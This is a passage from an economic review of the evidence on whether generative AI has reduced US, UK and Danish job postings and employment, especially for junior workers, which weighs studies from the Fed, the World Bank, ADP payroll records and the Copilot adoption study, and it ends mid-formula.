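A researcher who attributes the 12.5% to AI must assume that postings for copywriters and cooks would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test this directly, because 2023 without AI can't be observed, but researchers can check whether postings for the two occupations moved together beforehand. Postings for copywriters had also fallen 12.5% relative to those for cooks in the year before ChatGPT, so the later fall could be a continuation of that trend.

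A pre-trend like this doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Whatever caused the first fall might have ended in late 2022, in which case AI could have caused all of the second fall. The event study can't show whether this happened.

As the earlier example of two labour markets showed, the gap also overstates the losses if AI increases demand for the less exposed group.

### What New York and Dallas found

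Audoly and colleagues call an occupation highly exposed if it scores at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 40% of workers are in occupations that score zero, and fewer than 10% are in occupations that score 0.4 or more. The economists weight each occupation by its number of vacancies in 2019.

Audoly and colleagues found that job postings for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to those for less exposed occupations, but the decline began before 2022 and the trend didn't clearly change after ChatGPT's release. The gap also stopped widening after 2023, though it should have kept growing if firms were gradually replacing workers with AI. They conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but isn't its main cause.

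Dodini and Smith compared job postings in Texas across occupations within the same industry, so that a slump in the technology industry, for example, would not look like an effect of AI on programmers. They estimated how postings varied with the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, rather than dividing occupations into two groups. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023 and about 8% lower by the first quarter of 2025.

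They also followed firms that advertised throughout the period, and found that the fall came neither from firms closing nor from new firms that need fewer staff. Existing firms whose earlier postings were more exposed had cut their postings by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. The jobs these firms still advertised were less automatable than before.

### Why the two studies differ

| | New York | Dallas |
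|---|---|---|
| Area | United States | Texas, with a national check |
| Exposure | 0.2 or above against the rest | Continuous, per 10 points |
| Comparison | Across the whole economy | Within industries |
| Weights | Vacancies in 2019 | Not stated |
| Before ChatGPT | Gap already opening | Not discussed in the text |
| After 2023 | Gap stable | Gap widens, more slowly than before |

Texas can't be the explanation, because Dodini and Smith got similar results when they ran the same model on the whole country. The cutoff of 0.2 probably isn't either. It could dilute an effect by grouping programmers with people who have barely a fifth of their tasks exposed, but the New York economists got similar results with other cutoffs. Weights could matter if the Dallas result depends heavily on small occupations, but the article doesn't show whether it does.

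The difference in exposure scores is more serious. Dodini and Smith give medical records technicians a score of nearly 5%. But Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) lists medical record specialists, essentially the same job, among the most exposed occupations in the measure Anthropic published in March 2026. New York's description of its scores closely matches that measure, so Dodini and Smith seem to have used a different version.

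The units therefore differ. Dodini and Smith's figures imply that only about 4% of the tasks in a typical posting are automatable, so a gap of 10 points on their scale is more than twice the average score. Few jobs can score 50 or 60 points on this scale, so an 8% fall per 10 points is less alarming than it would be if such scores were common. The two versions may also rank occupations differently. If the Dallas version gives more weight to programming, which dominated early Claude use, its estimate will depend more on what happened to programmers.

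The industry comparison could account for most of the remaining conflict. In the invented economy below, there are only two industries.

| Postings | Start | After a technology slump | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms, exposed jobs | 800 | 400 | 432 |
| Technology firms, other jobs | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| Hospitals, exposed jobs | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Hospitals, other jobs | 800 | 800 | 800 |
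| Exposed postings per other posting, whole economy | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the slump, technology firms halve all their postings. Across the economy, exposed postings fall by a third relative to others, but the mix within each industry doesn't change. Afterwards, technology firms partly recover, while the ratio of exposed to other postings falls by a tenth in both industries, from 4.0 to 3.6 in technology firms. Economy-wide figures don't show this shift because the recovery in technology postings offsets it.

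In this economy, a New York-style study would correctly find an early fall and then a stable gap, while a Dallas-style study would correctly find no fall during the slump and a 10% fall later. Payroll data show a partly similar pattern. Replying to critics of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that with extra controls, the relative fall in employment started later but kept growing.

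The example doesn't establish that AI caused the shift within industries. Banks may have advertised for fewer programmers after 2022 because they had hired too many in 2021, and comparing those programmers with the same banks' security guards would not rule out that explanation. Without figures for the years before ChatGPT, the Dallas estimate is good evidence that firms moved away from automatable jobs but weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

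The timing of the Dallas decline raises some doubt about AI's role. The gap grew by five points in roughly the first year but by only three in the next five quarters, even as AI improved and spread. In this respect, the Dallas and New York results are more alike than the headlines suggest.

### A decline that started in spring 2022

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, make the most detailed case that something other than AI started the decline in postings. Both are economists at Google, which develops AI. They used 238 million Lightcast postings from September 2019 to August 2025 and ranked occupations by GPT-4's version of the β score. Postings for the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

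They add that firms could hardly have replaced many workers in the first months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI didn't let companies build the model into their own software until March 2023, and it released a version for large firms, with stronger privacy guarantees, that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

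A firm that expects to automate a job with AI can stop recruiting for it before installing anything. This could explain a fall in postings in 2023, but not in the summer of 2022, when few employers had any reason to expect such automation.

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when language models could not have been the cause. These occupations can therefore react more strongly to a shock unrelated to AI. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the 2022 fall to rising interest rates, which they think hit those industries hardest.

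*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank paper by Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), compares job postings for occupations that have similar exposure to AI but high or low substitution scores. Exposure measures whether AI is useful in an occupation, and substitution measures how likely employers are to use it in place of a person. Most scores combine the two. The paper uses 285 million Lightcast postings from 2018 to mid-2025.

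Postings for occupations with above-median substitution scores fell by an average of 12% relative to the rest. The gap was 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 18% by the third. It was 40% in administrative support and 30% in professional services. Liu and colleagues report no significant difference in posting trends before the release.

This design is stronger than a comparison of programmers with cooks, because AI is useful in both of the groups it compares. The widening gap also looks more like gradual adoption than New York's flat gap does. But the result depends on the substitution scores. Routine administrative jobs are easy for AI to take over, and they were declining long before language models, as the evidence on computers and routine work showed. Employers had also found them easy to move abroad or simplify. A group made up of these jobs could keep losing ground for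 those older reasons, even if its trend looked normal during the unusual years between 2018 and 2022.

### Changes within the same job

Employers may also keep advertising a job but change what it involves, and a study that gives each occupation a fixed score won't detect that. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored individual advertisements instead of occupations. They sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million postings in Lightcast from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model identified three to ten tasks in each advertisement, and another rated the tasks using much the same rubric as Eloundou and colleagues.

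Average exposure was 0.404 before ChatGPT's release and 0.389 afterwards. To see where such changes came from, the three researchers grouped postings into job types, each a combination of occupation, industry and seniority, and split the change since 2021 into three parts:

ΔE = Σ (w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σ w₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀)

Here, w is a job type's share of all postings and E is its average exposure. The subscript 0 refers to 2021 and 1 to a later quarter. The first part is the effect of advertising a different mix of jobs, the second is the effect of changing the tasks within each type, and the third arises when both happen together.

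Suppose half of all postings are for copywriters, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for cooks, with an exposure of 0.2. The average exposure is 0.50. Copywriters then fall to 40% of postings, and their exposure drops to 0.7 because their advertisements mention fewer writing tasks. The average falls by 0.10, to 0.40. The change in mix accounts for 0.06 of this fall and the change in tasks for 0.05. The interaction between them offsets 0.01, because the drop in copywriters' exposure now applies to a smaller share of postings.

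Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the movement in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to changes in the mix of jobs, 39.5% to changes in tasks and 8.5% to the interaction between the two. A study that only counts postings by occupation could therefore miss a large part of how firms are adjusting. The total change is small, however, at about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers note that both effects turned negative in the third quarter of 2023, around the time OpenAI released its product for large firms. For the mix of jobs, this timing is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it seems, because average exposure peaked in early 2022 and had been falling for more than a year before it dropped below its 2021 level. The change in tasks fits an AI explanation better, because it stayed near zero until mid-2023 and then grew. However, employers may also have begun to describe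 the same work differently, for instance because AI now drafts some of their advertisements.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis within each industry, the effect of changing tasks was about the same as before. The effect of the job mix was smaller but still negative from the third quarter of 2023. This supports the Dallas finding that firms shifted away from exposed jobs within industries, but the smaller effect suggests that part of the national shift came from changes in which industries were hiring.

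### Junior and senior posts

If AI mostly does the work of beginners, postings for junior staff should fall faster than postings for senior staff. Audoly and colleagues tested this within highly exposed occupations and found no clear trend in either direction. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, though junior postings levelled off sooner.

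The seniority labels weaken this evidence. Lightcast classes a posting as junior or senior only if the title or text clearly indicates it, and labels everything else intermediate. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 87% of postings were intermediate, 7% junior and 6% senior. Many intermediate jobs must be open to beginners, since Dodini and Smith found that fewer than half of a typical firm's advertisements ask for more than two years' experience. So if a firm stops advertising for a "marketing assistant", the junior count may not change.

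Researchers who classify jobs differently do find a larger fall in postings for lower-level jobs. Liu and colleagues used stated job requirements and found a relative fall of 20% for postings that didn't ask for extensive experience, against 12% on average. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) places every job on a seven-level scale and counts the lowest two levels as junior. It reports that the decline in exposed occupations is "heavily concentrated" in those two levels. Revelio sells labour market data, and its main results use its own exposure score.

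*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result by comparing firms. It studied listed companies whose share prices are sensitive to growth in the use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. After a major agent release in September 2025, these companies' postings grew more slowly, but only for non-senior jobs. Most postings in the occupation studies predate that release, so those studies provide little evidence about the effects of agents.

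### British adverts

UK vacancies have nearly halved since 2022. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, examines whether AI contributed to the decline. Schlicht combined several published measures of exposure to AI into one score and adjusted it to British employment patterns. The score agrees fairly well with what British firms report about their use of AI.

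Online adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. They fell by 23% in customer service and 22% in administrative work. Across 26 broad occupations, the rank correlation between exposure and growth in adverts was −0.70, where −1 would mean that ranking occupations by exposure exactly reversed their ranking by growth. With so few occupations, the true value could plausibly be from about −0.4 to −0.85, which would be a clear relationship even at the weaker end.

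Across industries, AI exposure had almost no relationship with the change in vacancies, with a correlation of +0.08. Schlicht attributes this to the mixture of jobs within each industry. That can't be the full explanation, because some industries have little mixture. High-exposure occupations make up 84% of employment in finance and 81% in information and communication, and vacancies in both industries fell heavily. Industries with low exposure must therefore have cut back as well, much as US restaurants did.

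Comparing occupations with industries still helps narrow down why exposed jobs fell in Britain. If the main cause were a slump in exposed industries, it should appear in the industry figures. It doesn't, so the cause is probably something that affects certain occupations whatever industry they are in. AI would fit that description, and so would the spread of remote work, which Schlicht also discusses.

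Schlicht's data can't settle the question of timing. The online advert data begin in 2018, so the post uses growth during 2019 as the baseline for 2023 to early 2026. This comparison skips 2022, when US postings for exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT was released.

### How much of the fall in vacancies AI could explain

Dodini and Smith calculate that AI automation reduced total job postings in Texas by about 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. By contrast, the US vacancy rate fell by 47%, from 7.5% in March 2022 to 4.0% in December 2025.

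If the 2.6% applied to all US vacancies, the rate in December 2025 would have been about 4.1% without AI (4.0 ÷ 0.974). AI would account for roughly 0.1 percentage points of the rate's 3.5-point fall.

The World Bank estimates imply a larger overall decline. If half of all postings are in occupations with above-median substitution scores, and AI had no effect on the other half, a relative fall of 12% would mean 6% fewer postings in total, and the third-year fall of 18% would mean 9% fewer.

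| Estimate | Fall in total postings | Vacancy rate without AI, December 2025 | Share of the fall since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodini and Smith, 2025 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, average | 6% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Liu and colleagues, third year | 9% | 4.4% | 11% |

Even in the largest estimate, AI accounts for only about a tenth of the fall, so the New York and Dallas conclusions can both be right. AI can measurably reduce demand for particular jobs without being the main reason that hiring slowed.

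Measuring from March 2022 makes AI's share of the fall in vacancies look smaller, because vacancies were then at the height of a job-switching boom. Between January 2024 and December 2025, the vacancy rate fell by only 1.1 points, from 5.1% to 4.0%. If the entire Dallas effect had occurred in those two years, it would explain about a tenth of that fall, but much of the effect had already appeared by the end of 2023.

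All of these totals are based on the assumption that AI had no effect on the occupations used for comparison. The true loss is smaller if AI led firms to move their hiring towards those occupations, and larger if it made employers in general more cautious about recruiting.

Some occupations would have lost a far larger share of their postings than all occupations combined. If the Dallas estimate holds at higher levels of exposure, postings for an occupation that scores 30 points above another would have fallen by about 22% relative to the other's by early 2025.

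### From postings to employment

Job postings can fall without employment falling. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 200 of them leave in one year, and employers advertise once for each replacement. If only 160 leave the following year, postings fall by 20% and employment doesn't change. Separations in the United States have been low since 2023, so some of the decline in postings probably occurred because employers had fewer workers to replace. This would distort comparisons between occupations if workers in jobs exposed to AI had become especially reluctant to leave them.

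In an occupation with 1,000 workers where 200 leave each year, employers must hire 200 people a year to keep employment steady. If they cut postings by 8% and hiring falls in proportion, they hire 184 people, and employment falls by 16, or 1.6%, in a year. A large drop in postings can therefore take years to reduce employment by a similar percentage, especially where turnover is low.

In early 2020, Iscenko and Curto Millet found, postings fell further in occupations more exposed to AI, but Anthropic's analysis of household survey data shows that unemployment rose much more among less exposed workers. Many office staff kept their jobs and worked from home while their employers stopped recruiting, whereas many cooks and bartenders lost their jobs.

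Postings can also understate a fall in hiring. Revelio Labs matched postings to companies' external hires and found that postings per hire had been rising for six years, so an employer that advertises as often as before may be hiring fewer people. The rise began too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

Occupation codes can also make a changed job look like a lost one. If a publisher replaces its advertisement for a copywriter with one for a "content strategist" who edits AI drafts, Lightcast may code the new job differently. The data would then show one fewer posting for copywriters and one more in another occupation, although the same person might be qualified for both jobs. Researchers need records of individual workers to find out whether anyone was worse off. Dodini and Smith report that Texas administrative records suggest an effect of AI on the employment and earnings of recent graduates.

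## Firms that adopt AI and what employers report

When researchers compare occupations, an ordinary slump in office work can look like an effect of AI. Comparing firms could avoid this problem. If two software companies employ the same kinds of people and pay the same interest rates, but only one has bought an AI coding assistant, a difference in their hiring is more likely to come from the assistant.

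The difference matters because hiring also fell at firms without the technology. Raymond and Dillon (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that large firms that never bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. The Dallas Fed's panel of surviving firms can't separate firms that used AI from those that didn't, because it ranks firms by how automatable their jobs were.

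### How researchers identify adopters

For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau questions each of about 1.2 million US businesses every 12 weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then changed the question to cover use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped. The survey counts every firm equally regardless of size, whereas surveys that lean towards large employers usually put adoption at 20% to 40%.

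The other common measure, job postings that ask for AI skills, can identify individual firms, but only 5.5% of firms had such a posting in 2025.

### Total postings and junior jobs

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve Board note, Liu and Webber (2026) combined both measures with Lightcast job postings from September 2023 to November 2025. They found no sign across 72 industries that more adoption led to fewer postings. An extra 10 percentage points of adoption was associated with 3.4% more postings a month later and 0.3% fewer after six months. The margin of error around the six-month estimate extends from 4% fewer to 3.4% more, so a modest fall remains possible.

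Liu and Webber's estimates for individual firms are much more precise. They followed about a million firms and measured adoption by the share of postings in which a firm asked for AI or machine-learning experience. When that share rose, total postings were slightly higher over the next six months and unchanged after a year. Even if AI caused the whole increase, which they do not claim, it would have raised postings in 2025 by 0.13% at most. A firm on a recruiting drive probably advertises for AI specialists along with other staff, which would explain why the rise soon fades.

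Liu and Webber warn that a steady total could hide heavy losses in particular occupations if firms moved their recruiting elsewhere. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, report losses of this kind among junior staff. They searched nearly 199 million postings for terms such as "LLM", then used a language model to pick out jobs that involved building generative AI into the firm's own work. By March 2025, 10,433 of their 281,111 US firms (3.7%) had advertised for one of these "integrators". These adopters accounted for 16% of employment.

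The May 2026 version of the paper uses LinkedIn profiles to compare staff numbers at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Junior employment followed the same path in both groups from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and was about 9% lower relative to other firms after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years.

Slower hiring caused the fall. Adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if they had followed the same trend as other firms, while junior departures also dropped, by about one per quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as an 80% cut, but they divide by 5.06 hires per quarter, which appears to be the average for all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is a cut of about 25%.

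A change in the mix of advertised jobs could reconcile the two studies. Suppose a firm employs 200 juniors, a quarter of whom leave each year, and advertises 50 junior and 50 senior jobs a year. After adopting AI, it advertises 40 junior and 60 senior jobs. The firm still advertises 100 jobs and lays nobody off, but its junior employment is 5% lower after one year and almost 9% lower after two.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Hosseini and Lichtinger find that total postings fell at adopters too, starting in early 2023. Liu and Webber's data begin in September 2023, after that decline had started, and their measure also includes firms that wanted older kinds of machine learning. But Hosseini and Lichtinger's postings go back only to late 2021, near the top of the technology hiring boom, so part of the decline they measure may be the end of that boom.

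### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Job postings show AI adoption only indirectly. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about it directly, surveying 25,000 people in late 2024 at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

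They found no difference in how total hours had changed, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. They could also rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of staff, which was about 8%. A fall like the 9% in the American study would have lowered that share by roughly 0.7 points, or about twice the limit.

The two groups of adopters differ considerably, however. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbot use, while very few American firms had advertised for integrators. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. Still, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on jobs even where employers also supplied their own chatbots and training. In their data, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may be why employers did not need fewer people.

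Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, and the decline across all 11 was about 0.6 percentage points of total employment. It fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adopting workplaces could explain at most 0.14 points, or about a quarter of the decline.

A limit of 2% rules out little, because AI had not yet saved much time. US workers report saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours with generative AI, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). If employers had turned all of that into job cuts, employment would be about 2% lower. A comparison between workplaces would show an even smaller drop, because about 40% of Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work. The limit on early-career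 jobs is more informative. Meng and Chen estimate that, if only young workers lost jobs, at most about a third of the time saved could have become job losses.

### Which way the errors run

Comparing hiring at firms with and without AI can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt it, researchers misclassify some firms, and firms without AI may change their hiring too. The invented figures below show how each problem distorts the comparison. In every row, the true effect of AI is to cut an adopter's hiring by 10%. Without AI, each firm would hire 100 people unless the row says otherwise.

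| What happens | Hires per adopter | Hires per other firm | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | 90 | 100 | −10% |
| Adopters were growing 5% faster anyway | 94.5 | 100 | −5.5% |
| Adopters were already cutting back by 5% | 85.5 | 100 | −14.5% |
| A third of the "other" firms secretly use AI | 90 | 96.7 | −7% |
| Other firms cut hiring by 5% in anticipation | 90 | 95 | −5% |
| Adopters win business from competitors | 94 | 96 | −2% |
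| Other firms hire people whom adopters turn away | 90 | 103 | −13% |

Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, comparing adopters with other firms can bias the result in either direction, even within one set of firms. Raymond and Dillon compared Copilot adopters with firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT's release. Adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the others, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. Neither figure measures the effect of AI, because adopters had hired heavily in 2021 and cut back in 2022, and most of the people they had hired were still on the payroll. A study of these years is therefore likely to exaggerate the harm from AI if it measures hiring and to miss it if it measures headcount.

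This is somewhat less of a concern for Hosseini and Lichtinger's results, because junior employment at adopters and other firms had not been diverging before 2023. They also found that adopters did not cut junior jobs more than other firms after interest-rate surprises between 2015 and 2021. That is useful evidence against interest rates as the cause, though none of those surprises came during a rate increase as steep as the one in 2022.

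Counting firms that use AI as non-adopters makes the effect of adoption look too small. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their method does this when staff use AI without an integrator, and the Danish comparison has the same problem.

Firms without AI may already be hiring less because they expect to automate, which would also push the estimate towards zero. In Denmark, early-career jobs fell equally at workplaces with and without chatbots. This would happen if both kinds of employer were hiring less because they expected to automate, but also if the cause were unrelated to AI, and comparing adopters with non-adopters can't distinguish between these explanations.

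Junior employment at American adopters began to fall in early 2023, before most of them had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that these firms were preparing for automation. If so, firms that never advertised for an integrator may have been preparing too, and the true effect would be larger than 9%. But junior employment could also have fallen early because adopters had some other reason to cut back.

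Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can understate or overstate job losses among workers as a whole. Humlum and Vestergaard note that adopters might grow by poaching staff from other firms, which would hide job losses. If applicants whom adopters reject find work at firms without AI, the comparison overstates the loss.

### Using contract dates to measure the effect of Copilot

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so Raymond and Dillon use contract review dates that firms had set before they could buy Copilot. They studied 5,414 firms that already managed their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Each firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers would meet at the review anyway, which made it easier to get Copilot approved then than at other times. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

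Reviewed firms also hired fewer technical workers, about 51 a quarter instead of 55. Only about a fifth of firms had adopted AI because of the review. If the whole fall happened at those firms, their hiring dropped by 29%, to about 39 a quarter. Their hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with no detectable fall for experienced ones. Departures did not change. Firms posted fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which points to weaker demand for workers rather than poorer matching.

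The 29% estimate is right only if reviews affect hiring solely through Copilot. Two checks support this assumption. Reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews held afterwards had no effect on the hiring of workers such as accountants. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that the product reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help sell it.

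This is the strongest evidence so far that adopting generative AI causes firms to hire less. It covers one tool and one group of workers, mostly at large firms. The data end in mid-2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions, so they provide little evidence about newer AI agents.

Copilot's share of the wider slowdown is much less certain. Average technical hiring at these firms fell from 55.3 hires a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of that fall to Copilot if they count only the average effect of a review, and 19% if they count only the adopters prompted by a review. The share rises to 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly as the prompted ones. That figure is the least certain, because firms that rushed to buy Copilot may have had different plans from firms that waited for a review.

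Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, addressed the same problem in Europe by predicting each EU firm's adoption from that of similar US firms. In data on more than 12,000 firms, adoption raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. These findings are compatible with the Copilot result, because Raymond and Dillon found no change in total technical headcount after a year.

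### What employers say

Most employers say AI has not changed how many people they employ. TechForge (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which over 90% of firms reported no measurable effect on headcount over three years. Liu and Webber cite New York Fed surveys from 2025 in which very few firms had laid people off because of AI in the past year, though firms expected more layoffs and less hiring in the future.

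Those answers can be true even where AI has cut hiring sharply. The firms in the Copilot study employed about 8,000 people on average, so 16 fewer technical hires a quarter came to 0.2% of the workforce. An executive at such a firm could report no measurable change in headcount even if junior programmers found far fewer openings there.

Employers' predictions deserve more caution. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI, but layoffs have stayed low since then.

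Firms have reasons to exaggerate how much they are replacing staff with AI. Investors would rather hear that explanation for job cuts than that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people in 2021. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger. Few firms had had time to automate much by then. A company that sells AI also gains from presenting itself as proof that the product works.

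Other firms may understate AI's role to avoid bad publicity or worrying their staff. Some may not know that AI has affected their hiring. When a team leader finds that, with AI, the team can do its work without replacing someone who left, nobody has to record AI as the reason, and the executive who answers the survey may never hear about it.

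## Payroll records of young and experienced workers

Payroll records list everyone a firm paid each month, whereas job postings show only what the firm was looking for. The records can therefore show that a team has stopped replacing its juniors, which an executive may not notice. If they include age and job title, researchers can follow 23-year-old and 45-year-old accountants as distinct groups. Researchers can also compare the names from one month to the next to count hires and separations separately.

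### How hiring alone can shrink a workforce

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people, loses 40% of them each year and replaces them all. The table shows three ways it could shrink by 5% in a year.

| What changes | Hires | Departures | Employment after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Hiring falls to 35% | 350 | 400 | 950 |
| Separations rise to 45% | 400 | 450 | 950 |
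| Hiring falls to 30%, separations to 35% | 300 | 350 | 950 |

If 40% of an occupation's 1,000 workers leave each year and annual hiring falls from 40% to 35% of the workforce, the occupation loses 50 jobs in the first year without any increase in layoffs. If both rates then stayed the same, employment would be about 17% lower after 43 months, the time between November 2022 and June 2026. The number of employees could fall by the same amount if layoffs had risen, or if departures had fallen but hiring had fallen even more.

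### The gap in the ADP records

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. For the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The three economists divided occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β score.

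Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

That doesn't mean 19% of these young people were out of work because of AI. Employment of the whole age group fell by only about 2%. If two groups of occupations each start with 1,000 young workers and 100 people move from one to the other, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 18%, even though nobody has lost work. The people who moved might still be worse off, for example if they had trained as accountants and ended up working in shops.

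Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. A general fall in demand for exposed work, such as accounting or programming, would have reduced the need for older staff too, so it is not a good explanation for the gap among young workers.

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened to 19%. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16% as their main results, but those figures came from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm. In the latest version, that regression gives a relative fall of about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next. With the stricter sample rules of the August 2025 version, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is 5% and not statistically significant. The evidence that individual firms shifted away from exposed young workers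 is therefore weaker than one would infer from the 19% shortfall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of AI exposure. Among young workers, hiring dropped more sharply in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, and separations there dropped by a similar amount or more. This pattern resembles the last row of the table and matches what Hosseini and Lichtinger found for junior staff at firms that adopted AI.

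Part of the drop in hiring happened because fewer people left, so firms had fewer workers to replace. But if that were the only cause, employment would have stayed level.

Employment growth also varied with the type of AI use. The economists used the Anthropic Economic Index to measure how much of the Claude use related to each occupation automated work and how much augmented it. Each additional standard deviation of automating use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and with much smaller differences at older ages. Augmenting use was associated with no significant difference for the young and slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The fall in the most exposed fifth was also steepest, at about 19%, in the states that used Claude most relative to their labour force.

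This is the study's best evidence that AI contributed, because there is no obvious reason for high interest rates to hurt young people mainly where AI is used to automate work. But the regression compares only types of use, without controls for education or remote work. The states that use Claude most may also have more technology firms.

Base pay hardly responded, and starting pay for young new hires had no clear relation to exposure. Search theory predicts that when demand falls, hiring drops more if wages are slow to adjust, so this result is consistent with a fall in demand for beginners. However, ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

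### Whether other records show the same gap

The ADP sample has too many large firms and manufacturers to represent the whole economy, and it includes only firms that survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the survey. The survey gap is not significantly different from zero.

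The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than unexposed ones. Young people may have found exposed jobs in schools, hospitals and government offices, which make up a smaller part of the ADP sample. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which particularly affected those sectors. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap is about 5 points, still far below ADP's.

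Government records that link workers to employers provide a better check, because their coverage doesn't depend on which payroll company a firm chooses. They identify a worker's industry but not the occupation. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, ranked combinations of industry and state, such as banking in Ohio, by exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The drop was mainly due to reduced hiring and appeared in most sectors.

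Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. The rate recovered because employment had shrunk. For example, if employers with 1,000 workers cut annual hiring from 400 people to 350 and still lose 40% of their staff each year, their workforce shrinks by an eighth, to 875, where departures equal hires. The hiring rate is then 350 ÷ 875, or 40%, the same as before the cut.

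The drop in hiring came immediately after ChatGPT's release, too soon for most firms to have automated much work. Firms might have stopped recruiting because they expected to automate work later, or something else that happened at about the same time might have caused the drop. Some of Tucker's estimates also show trends changing around the start of the pandemic.

AI use is heaviest in programming, so programmers' employment is a useful test for displacement. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used the monthly household survey to follow occupations in which programming is an important skill, which make up about 3.7% of US employment. The number of these "coders" grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% afterwards.

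Part of that slowdown could have come from weak growth in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, the two economists calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had remained a constant share of each industry:

z = Σ sᵢgᵢ

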